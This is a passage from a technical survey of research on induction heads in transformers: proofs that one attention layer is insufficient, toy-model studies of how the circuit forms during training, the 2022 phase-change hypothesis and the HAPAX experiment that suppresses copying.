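Elhage and colleagues also reported induction heads in large models, again based on K-composition with a previous-token head. To study these heads at scale, however, Olsson and colleagues defined them by two behaviours on repeated random tokens instead of identifying them from the weights. The first is *prefix matching*, in which the head attends to earlier tokens that came right after the current token, or after the last few tokens. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the attention it gives to the token that the induction rule selects.

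Anyone who can run a model and record its attention can apply this definition to a model of any size. But heads that use shifted keys and heads that use copied addresses both meet it, so a high score on repeated random tokens doesn't show which circuit produced the score.

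## What proofs and small trained models show about how the circuit forms

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not in their one-layer models. That doesn't show that one layer is too few, because a model may fail to learn something it has the capacity to do. The finished weights also don't show how training produced them. Researchers have since proved what models of each depth can and can't do, and have trained small models on artificial sequences for which they know the best possible predictions.

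### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. The input is a sequence of $n$ tokens, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$. At each position $i$, the correct output is the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of $\sigma_i$:

$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j+1}, \qquad j = \max\{\,l < i : \sigma_l = \sigma_i\,\}$$

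If there is no earlier copy, the correct output is a special symbol meaning "none". For the text A B C A, the correct outputs are none, none, none and B.

Suppose a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision per number solves this task for every sequence of length $n$. Sanford and colleagues prove that

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product of the three must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. This holds even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length, and precision that grows with $\log n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. If the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, $\log n$ doubles, but the minimum size of the one-layer model grows a thousandfold.

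The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know $i^*$, and she can send Bob only one message. The message must have at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them at a place where they differ.

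Alice and Bob now build a sequence together:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \,?$$

Bob supplies the $e$ tokens, writing "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 for the others. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. At the final "?", the induction rule gives the token after the earlier "?", which is 0, Alice's second bit.

Neither of them knows the whole sequence, but they can share the work of calculating a head's output at the last position. That output is a weighted average, so it splits into sums over Alice's tokens and sums over Bob's:

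$$\text{output} = \frac{S_{\text{Alice}} + S_{\text{Bob}}}{Z_{\text{Alice}} + Z_{\text{Bob}}}$$

Each $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over one person's positions, and each $S$ is the sum of the same terms multiplied by the value vectors. Both people know the final "?", so Bob can include it in his sums. In a one-layer model, the key and value at a position depend only on the token there and its place in the sequence, and both people know the query, so Alice can calculate her sums from her own bits. For each head, she sends Bob $m$ numbers for the weighted average of her value vectors and one for their total weight, a constant multiple of $hmp$ bits across all heads. Bob adds his own sums, finishes the calculation and reads off the answer. Since Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k+1$, $hmp$ must grow with $n$.

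This argument no longer holds with a second attention layer. Once a previous-token head has run, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains the token before it, which is one of Bob's, so Alice can't calculate her sums alone. Adding an MLP layer doesn't affect the argument, because the proof already allows the steps before and after attention to be arbitrary functions of a single position.

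The theorem describes how model size must grow with sequence length, however, and barely constrains models of ordinary size. Twelve heads that each move 64 numbers at 16 bits of precision give a product of 12,288, while the models that Elhage and colleagues trained could process at most 2,048 tokens. The bound therefore doesn't exclude induction in their one-layer models. It also concerns models that are right on every possible sequence, but a language model only has to be right often. For small models, training experiments provide better evidence. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn.

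*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can do basic induction. In this construction, the first layer needs only the tokens' relative positions, and the second needs only to compare the tokens themselves. A harder version of the task requires matching the last several tokens instead of one. Earlier work had shown that three layers with one head each are enough for a match of any length, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two are enough.

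### Training around a part that already works

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed induction heads forming during training in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in its second layer. Each training sequence had five items: an image of a handwritten character, its label, an image of a different character, its label, and finally a character of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the final character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random for every sequence, so memorizing labels from earlier sequences did not help. The standard version used 50 kinds of character and five labels.

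The loss first fell to a plateau where the model was right half the time. It had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, but not how to tell which was correct. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20% accuracy. Much later, the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and strong induction heads appeared in the second layer. The model did equally well on kinds of character that were not in its training data.

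One explanation for a long plateau and a sudden drop is that the circuit has several parts, none of which is much use without the others. A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows the effect. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and training has to raise $a$, $b$ and $c$ from near 0 until their product is 1. The force on $a$ is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

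When all three are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ were already 1, it would be 0.9, or 90 times as strong. So all three grow very slowly at first, and as each grows it speeds up the others. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, the loss decays exponentially with no plateau.

To find such parts in the real model, Singh and colleagues developed a method called clamping. They set the activations of one part of the calculation to the correct values from the first training step, so the rest of the model trained with that part already working. In these runs, they kept only the strongest second-layer head. Earlier studies had mostly measured or altered saved copies of a model after training, which can show that a part formed as the loss fell, but not whether the part's absence had been delaying that fall.

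| What the researchers supplied from the start | What the model still had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | What to copy from it, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| A complete previous-token head | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
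| A complete previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |
| Copying the label | The previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| A complete previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The researchers conclude that three parts interact to cause the drop: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Most earlier work had concentrated on the match and assumed that copying was easy. Changes to the data support treating matching and copying as separate parts. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when it had more labels. Neither change slowed the other part, but each delayed the drop in the full model.

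The division into exactly three is less certain than the table may suggest, because it rests partly on judging whether a curve looks exponential, and the researchers describe the last curve only as "more exponential". But the experiments do rule out the simplest explanation, that the plateau is just the time it takes to learn to attend to the previous token, because supplying that attention made almost no difference.

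The same model also had more induction heads than it needed. All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest one switched on, and also about 98% with only that one switched off. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. A researcher who removed heads one at a time might have concluded that seven of the eight had nothing to do with the task, though together those seven could do nearly all of it. Models trained with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to have sped up training without being necessary to the result.

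### Which part forms first, and how long it takes

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplify a similar task enough to prove how training proceeds. The context contains $N$ item-label pairs and then repeats one of the items, whose label the model must give. Items and labels are random vectors of length $D$. Each pair also has a random position vector, which is attached to the item and, with its two halves swapped, to the label. The same matrix $M$ performs the swap for every pair, so the model can learn to match each label to its item.

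The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. The researchers merge the query and key matrices into one, the QK circuit, and drop the value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it, so its output can't interfere with what is already there. This leaves $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64.

Their first theorem is that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of $D$. The proof uses symmetry. The items are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating all of them together gives equally likely data, and the average gradient stays the same. A matrix that no rotation or reflection changes must be a multiple of the identity. Repeating the argument for labels and positions shows that each block of the weights must be zero, a multiple of the identity, or a combination of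 the identity and $M$. That leaves three free numbers in the first layer, twelve in the second and four in the output. Weights that all start at zero already have this form, and every gradient has it too, so training preserves it.

When the researchers trained the model, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
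- $\gamma$, in the output layer, gives the retrieved label as the answer.

These are the previous-token head, the match and the copy, the same three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the loss followed much the same course and fell slightly sooner, so the other 16 numbers don't seem to help the circuit form. Reddy (2023) had already described an induction head with three numbers. Muşat and colleagues say his three correspond exactly to theirs, and they add a derivation of how gradient descent learns them.

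Their second theorem says that the parts always form in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, so the head that runs first is the last to be learned. It also gives the amount of training each part needs before its number passes one half:

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

An untrained attention layer attends to everything equally and returns the average of the context. The right label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$, so there is a gradient of order $1/N$ towards outputting it. Once $\gamma$ is in place, the answer improves if the second layer attends to the right label. The untrained first layer gives that label only a faint trace of its own item, again of order $1/N$, and the gradient on $\beta$ is of order $1/N^2$. When both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ work, sharpening the trace improves the answer at once, and $\alpha$ then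 forms quickly. Doubling the number of pairs in a long context therefore roughly quadruples the training needed for the whole circuit. Numerical experiments agreed with this.

The proofs need strong assumptions. The result about 19 directions requires weights that start at exactly zero, gradients averaged over all possible data instead of a batch, and data with no preferred direction. The result about timing also requires that only the three numbers can change, that training is a continuous flow instead of separate steps, that all the vectors are at right angles (which needs $D \geq 2N$), and that the question is always about the last pair. Starting from zero is a common stand-in for starting from small random weights, and the experiments support the restriction to three numbers. Leaving out MLP layers and additional heads is harder to justify, since Singh and colleagues found that extra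 heads change how long the circuit takes to form.

### Counting what followed

In these tasks the answer occurs once in the context. In ordinary text, the current token may have occurred many times with different tokens after it, so the best prediction is a set of probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, study this case with Markov chains, random sequences in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. They drew new transition probabilities for every training sequence, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

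Take a chain with three possible tokens and the sequence

A B A C A B B A B C A

A sequence ends in A, which has already occurred four times, followed three times by B and once by C. An induction head gives the same score to every position that came after an A, so the softmax gives each of these four positions a weight of one quarter. Copying the tokens with these weights gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The head thus turns counts into proportions without a separate counting step. Edelman and colleagues call this a *statistical induction head* and prove that a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer can produce it.

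| Next token | How often it occurs anywhere | How often it followed A | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/11 = 0.45 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| B | 4/11 = 0.36 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| C | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

The last column uses the formula $(c+1)/(N_A+k)$, where $c$ is the number of times the token followed A, $N_A$ is the number of times any token followed A, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. The 1 is added because all transition probabilities were equally likely in advance, so four examples are not enough to rule out A after A. With a hundred times as many examples in the same proportions, the estimate for B would be 301/403, or 0.747, and the correction would hardly matter.

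During training, Edelman and colleagues' models first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token occurred anywhere in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to predicting from what had followed the current token. In the example, the last switch changes the most likely prediction from A to B. The researchers suspect that learning the easier strategy delays learning the better one. When they altered the training sequences so that overall frequencies were useless, models learned to use transitions sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. They also found that the first layer receives a useful signal only to the extent that the second layer is near its correct weights, which fits the order that Muşat and colleagues proved. On the way to the solution, the first layer also developed a preference for looking back an odd number of tokens, although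 only looking back by one helps.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain what moves a model out of the stage where it uses overall frequencies. A rough calculation suggests that neither layer should improve at all, because attention to the previous token is useless without the match, and the match is useless without attention to the previous token. A more careful one shows that each has a small advantage by itself:

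- In a random chain, the token just before the current one is slightly more likely than its overall frequency to come next. Attending to it is therefore a slightly better guess than attending everywhere, whatever the second layer does.
- A token that often follows the current one tends to have the current one among the tokens before it. Even an untrained first layer, which averages over those tokens, leaves a faint trace of this for the second layer to match.

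A test of the calculation replaced the second-to-last token of each training sequence with a randomly drawn token, which removes the first advantage. Before the change, attention to the previous token grew in proportion to training time. After it, attention was slower to start and grew with the square of training time, as predicted.

Their theory also predicts how long the circuit takes to form. For a model that makes one prediction at the end of a sequence of $N$ tokens, the time is proportional to $N/\log N$. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens would then take about 3.2 times as much training, compared with 16 times under the $N^2$ law. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context contains more irrelevant pairs but still only one useful pair. In a chain with ten possible tokens, a longer context contains more examples of every transition.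 There is no reason to expect either formula to hold for English.

### Memorising the training data instead

Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every sequence, which *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises as assuming unlimited data. When the number of chains is limited, a model can instead memorise them all, identify the current one from the context, and use its stored probabilities. This takes fewer tokens than estimating the probabilities afresh, but it fails on any new chain.

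Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on a fixed set of $K$ chains, each with ten possible tokens. They compared the models' predictions with those of four ideal strategies.

| | Uses how often each token occurs | Uses which token follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the context | Overall frequencies | Statistical induction head |
| Recognises a stored chain | Recognition from frequencies | Recognition from transitions |

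All the models began by using overall frequencies. When $K$ was below about 94, they went on to memorise the chains and never formed an induction head. Above that, they abruptly formed one and could predict chains that were not in the training data. For $K$ between about 94 and roughly 7,000, though, this ability was temporary. With enough training, the models memorised the training chains and got worse at predicting new ones. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how long the change took, and a second method gave about 5,000.

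The circuit that recognises chains works differently from an induction head. The first attention layer again fetches the previous token, and the first MLP layer turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector. The second attention layer spreads its attention widely and averages the vectors of all the pairs, rather than attending to matches. The second MLP layer combines this average with the current token to predict the next one. An MLP layer has to encode the pairs because the average of a purely linear encoding would contain only the overall frequencies.

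Activation patching supports this description. When the researchers patched the average from one chain's sequence into the model's run on another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain. The average therefore identifies the task, much like the head outputs that Todd and colleagues extracted from language models.

Gibson and colleagues explain the sharpness of the first threshold as a race between memorisation and induction heads. Once one circuit predicts better than the other, the model relies on it more, which weakens the gradient that would improve the other. They trained 64 models that differed only in their random starting point, with the number of chains close to 94. Some formed an induction head fairly early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. To test their explanation, the researchers slowed the growth of attention to the previous token,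 and induction heads then needed about twice as many chains to win. When they made memorising easier by telling the second MLP layer which chain it was processing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither change altered how well an induction head could eventually predict, so the outcome must depend on speed as well as on which solution is better.

The averaging circuit can also generalise to new chains. In a reduced model that couldn't form an induction head, it predicted them about as well as the ideal strategy, provided there were very many training chains and the averaged vector had about as many numbers as there were transition probabilities (100 here). So induction heads aren't the only way for a transformer to learn from its context, even on a task that suits them perfectly.

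### Rare tokens, bursts and competing heads

The training data affect this competition in other ways too. Several earlier studies, including Reddy's, found that models learn from context more readily when the data contain many rare classes and when classes are "bursty", meaning that a class tends to appear several times in a sequence or not at all. Words in real text have both properties. For example, a surname may be absent from most documents and appear twenty times in one.

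Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the 2025 symmetry argument to a wider class of tasks and derive these effects for a two-layer model with one head per layer. Some tokens in their data are common and have a usual partner, as "San" has "Francisco". Others are so rare that the model can't learn a partner for them. The model can predict usual partners directly from the current token, without attention, and it learns to do so first. This removes most of the reason to learn anything else for those cases. If $f_r$ is the proportion of rare tokens, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has something other than its usual partner, the gradient towards the induction head shrinks by a factor of

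$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

For example, if 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens depart from their usual partner 20% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If half the tokens are rare, it rises to 0.6. The factor is the fraction of cases that memorised pairs get wrong. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very large vocabulary and fully learned pairs.

A second theorem covers bursts, where the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in the context. The gradient towards the induction head is then $b$ times as large, as long as $b$ is small compared with the number of pairs in the context. Each copy pushes the weights in the same direction, while the irrelevant pairs push in no consistent direction.

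Induction heads can also compete with one another. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can sit in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting strength of two of the possible matching connections, between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3, and recorded which circuit formed. A strong start for the connection between layers 2 and 3 tended to favour the circuit in those layers. But the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to form only when both connections started strong, even though it doesn't use the connection between layers 2 and 3.

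The researchers suggest that the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 help each other because they share a previous-token head, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 interferes with both because it uses the same layers for different jobs. On this account, strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3 can hold back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. Their plots of individual training runs appear to support this. In any case, the initial strength of a circuit's own connections doesn't reliably predict whether it will form, even in a model with three heads.

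### What carries over to language

The main advantage of an artificial task is that researchers know the ideal predictions, which nobody can write down for English. Gibson and colleagues could identify the strategy a model was using by measuring how close its predictions came to each of four formulas. The small models also take so little compute to train that researchers can repeat an experiment with dozens of random starting points, or interfere with training from the first step.

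The studies are most convincing when they show that something is possible. A transformer can adapt to its context without an induction head, and removing a head can have almost no effect even though that head is able to do the task. These facts hold whatever language models turn out to do, and anyone who interprets a language model has to allow for them. Numbers such as 94 chains or a time proportional to $N^2$ are specific to a particular task and model.

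Even small additions to a model can change the circuit. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues left out MLP layers because their task doesn't need them. Gibson and colleagues included them, and the queries, keys and values of the trained induction heads passed mostly through the first MLP layer, even though induction doesn't require it. Their formula for training time also held only for a simple training method and a simple way of encoding position. They report that more sophisticated versions of both, like those in large language models, introduce effects the theory doesn't capture.

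Language modeling also involves many skills at once. In Singh and colleagues' task, a model that can't do induction is stuck at 50% accuracy, so the loss clearly shows when it learns. A language model can keep improving at spelling, grammar and factual recall before it learns induction, and its loss averages over all of these skills. Language models do show a sudden change in training at about the time induction heads form, but the clamping experiments can't establish that the cause is the same.

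Musat and colleagues defend the use of artificial tasks by pointing to an earlier finding that generalized. Researchers first noticed the influence of rare and bursty data on in-context learning in artificial tasks, and later work found it in more general settings. Results about the direction of an effect may well carry over more often than exact formulas do, and some can be tested directly. For instance, Singh and colleagues found that more labels made copying harder for their models to learn, and they suggest that a larger vocabulary might likewise delay induction heads in language models. One could test this by training two language models that differ only in vocabulary size. The comparison would be imperfect, because a larger vocabulary also splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which changes how often each one repeats.

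## Whether in-context learning arrives with induction heads during training

The sudden drop in loss that Muşat and colleagues traced to the induction head in an artificial task has a counterpart in language models. Olsson and colleagues found a short period early in training when induction heads appear and models become much better at using their context. In 2022 they proposed that the heads cause most of the improvement. A later experiment that held back copying during training shows how much the truth of that proposal depends on what one counts as in-context learning.

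### The hypothesis of 2022

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

Literal copying couldn't explain that much in-context learning, because a model that translates a sentence has no earlier copy of the translation to repeat. The hypothesis therefore relies on a looser rule. A basic induction head completes A B … A with B, while a looser one would complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B.

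To show that such heads exist, the researchers searched a model with 13 billion parameters for heads that follow the strict rule on repeated random tokens, then tested those heads on other text. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next. Another was tested on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. These are a few chosen examples, and the translation head didn't always raise the probability of the right word directly. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

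### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues trained or collected 34 models, from one layer up to 40, some with MLP layers and some without. They had saved copies of each model at many points in training, and for each copy they measured the token-loss difference and every head's prefix-matching score. In models with more than one layer, several things happened in the same period, which they put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (and, for the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion):

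- Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly.
- The token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.
- The loss curve had a small bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after.
- The model's predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens began to change in a new direction.

A token-loss difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the actual 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the actual 50th. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is 1.16. Before this period, the loss mostly stopped improving around the 50th token of a text. Afterwards, it kept falling past that token. Olsson and colleagues call this event a *phase change*. It took place in the first few percent of training in the large models and did not occur in one-layer models.

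The same paragraph of *Harry Potter* that Elhage and colleagues used shows what the models learned. "The Dursleys" occurs several times and splits into four tokens, ending with "leys". During the phase change, the models became much better at predicting this "leys" from the earlier occurrences. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the models now predicted the "D" that begins "Dursley".

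The model's mistake on "Potter" is better evidence for an induction head than its success on "leys". An induction head would cause both, but many other improvements would also help a model predict "leys", and few would make it worse at "Potter". Still, this is one passage, which the researchers offered as an illustration.

### Moving the phase change

If induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference, making them easier to form should make the jump come sooner. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture, which they called *smeared keys*. Each head mixes the key at every position with the key from the position before it:

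$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 1, the head works normally. If it is near 0, the key at each position comes from the previous token. A single layer can then do induction, because the architecture shifts the keys by one token, which would otherwise require a previous-token head.

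One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, although ordinary one-layer models never did. In two-layer models it came earlier than usual.

The smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence than the co-occurrence, because the researchers changed the architecture and a predicted effect followed. It also counts against the explanation that the phase change is the point where models learn to combine heads from different layers in general, since a one-layer model can't do that but still showed the change once it had smeared keys. But smeared keys let every head match on the previous token for any purpose, so they may help with more than induction. The researchers tested them only in one- and two-layer models, and concluded that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large gain from context. A bigger model could have other mechanisms as well.

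### The researchers' own doubts

Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. They had saved the large models only 14 or 15 times each during training, at intervals that doubled, so events that happened at different times could look simultaneous. Other mechanisms might also form during the phase change. For example, all the heads that depend on earlier heads might appear together. Large models have many more heads, so the ones that don't do induction could then account for more of the improvement in those models than induction heads do.

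The token-loss difference also stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, but this doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same. The model keeps improving at the 50th token, and reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder. The case that induction heads account for most of the gain is therefore stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

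The researchers rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where removing induction heads took away almost all of the measured in-context learning. They rated it as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models. Later accounts of the paper often leave out this distinction.

### Predicting when induction heads form

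Other researchers have reported phase changes after as few as 64 million tokens, far earlier than in Olsson and colleagues' models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied what determines the timing in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size (the number of passages a model processes before each weight update) and the context size (the number of tokens in each passage). They also trained some larger models and added six from Pythia, a public family of models with saved copies from early in training. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first bend as the point where induction heads emerge.

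For batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of updates before that point was approximately

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before induction heads form. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more text, which explains part of the disagreement over timing.

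Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across 35 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

However, the constant $T$ probably doesn't carry over to every training setup. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with a context size of 8,192 and about a million tokens per update. For those values the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well below the 1 to 3 billion they observed. Their context size lies outside the range used for the fit. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues did so over only the first 1% of training, about 10 million tokens.

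Aoyama and colleagues also selected training passages to vary how many contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch and context size fixed. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it didn't start to rise significantly earlier or later. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, presumably because such short passages rarely repeat anything. However, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction from artificial data with a context of four tokens, so a short context isn't an obstacle in itself.

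A further experiment shows what kind of repetition matters. The researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of English and controlled two quantities:

- *Frequency* is the proportion of tokens that complete the pattern A B … A, where a token that had B after it comes up again.
- *Reliability* is how often B then follows again.

Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.3, but not when the two values were swapped. Both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs (3% of tokens), but in the second, copying would be wrong nine times out of ten. Over 60 models, the final prefix-matching score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency, so how often copying is right matters more than how often the chance to copy arises.

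These findings weaken one argument for the 2022 hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues thought it highly improbable that two sharp changes would coincide across so many models by chance. But models that shared a dataset were trained on the same text in the same order, so if size doesn't affect the timing, they should all form induction heads at about the same point. Any other change that depends on the text and the number of updates would also occur at a similar point in each model. The coincidence still needs an explanation, but the 34 models can't be counted as 34 independent instances of it.

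### Training a model without rewarding copying

If models form induction heads because text repeats itself, removing the reward for predicting repeats should hinder those heads. Researchers can then see which other abilities still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025, revised 2026) reports such an experiment, using a method called HAPAX after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

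Training normally counts the loss at every position. HAPAX omits the loss at each position $j$ where the token and the one before it repeat an earlier pair:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In the sequence A B C A B D, the rule masks only the second B. The second A still counts toward the loss because C A is a new pair. The D counts too, although an induction head would wrongly predict C there. Masked tokens stay in the model's context, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them.

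The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalized an induction head's attention pattern, the model learned to get the same information from a neighboring position and kept copying. When they reset every head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a small model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. Because models kept learning to copy while the data rewarded it, the researchers changed the reward instead.

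The main comparison used two one-billion-parameter models trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. HAPAX masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%.

To check that copying had become weaker, they gave each model a random sequence of 25 tokens followed by its first 24 tokens again, and asked it to predict the 25th token again. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. They also trained a control model with the same number of masked positions in each passage, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for HAPAX. The control also lost nearly a third of its training signal, so the drop comes from which positions HAPAX masks.

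In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token that induction would predict.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, with five worked examples in each prompt. In some tasks, an example can have the same answer as the question being tested, so a model could succeed by copying it. The researchers therefore ran every task again, using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

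| Test | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Present tense to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Topic of a news story | 32.7% | 5.6% |

Suppressing copying lowered the overall score on the abstractive tasks by about one percentage point. The two models differed significantly on 22 of the 34 tasks, and HAPAX was better on 13 of those. With the correct answer excluded, it was better on 26 of 28, and both models started to learn the tasks at about the same time. Results were similar for a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each. HAPAX scored 25.2% and the normally trained model scored 23.0%, or 30.3% and 18.4% with the correct answer excluded.

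### How much weight the HAPAX result can bear

The figure of 22.1% against 15.1% probably overstates how good HAPAX is at abstractive learning. HAPAX ignores the loss where an induction head would be right but still counts it where an induction head would be wrong, as at the D above. Training therefore teaches the model to avoid repeating earlier text, and its accuracy on repeated natural text did fall over time. When the experimenters remove the correct answer from the examples, every answer in the prompt is wrong, so avoiding repetition helps. This effect is clearest on tasks with few possible answers. When the model had to judge a sentence's sentiment, excluding the answer lowered the normal model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% but raised HAPAX's from 17.4% to 36.8%.

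The fairest comparison comes from tasks whose answers rarely repeat. Excluding the answer made almost no difference on these tasks, and HAPAX led even without the exclusion. It scored 39.8% against 30.3% on four tasks about word forms and meanings, and 6.1% against 4.3% on translating single words.

Other limits are harder to overcome. Accuracy was low throughout, and below 3% for both models on some tasks, such as antonyms and translation from Polish. We can learn little about what a task requires by comparing two models that can hardly do it. The main comparison also uses a single random starting point. The researchers saw the same pattern from two others, but on different hardware and with different numerical precision. They stopped the randomly masked control after 5,000 of the 19,900 steps.

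HAPAX also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for normal training and 2.70 for the control. The gap of 1.09 nats between the HAPAX and normal models means the normal model typically gave the actual next token about three times as much probability. Repeated text accounts for the gap, since the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the normal one when tested on tokens that copying can't predict.

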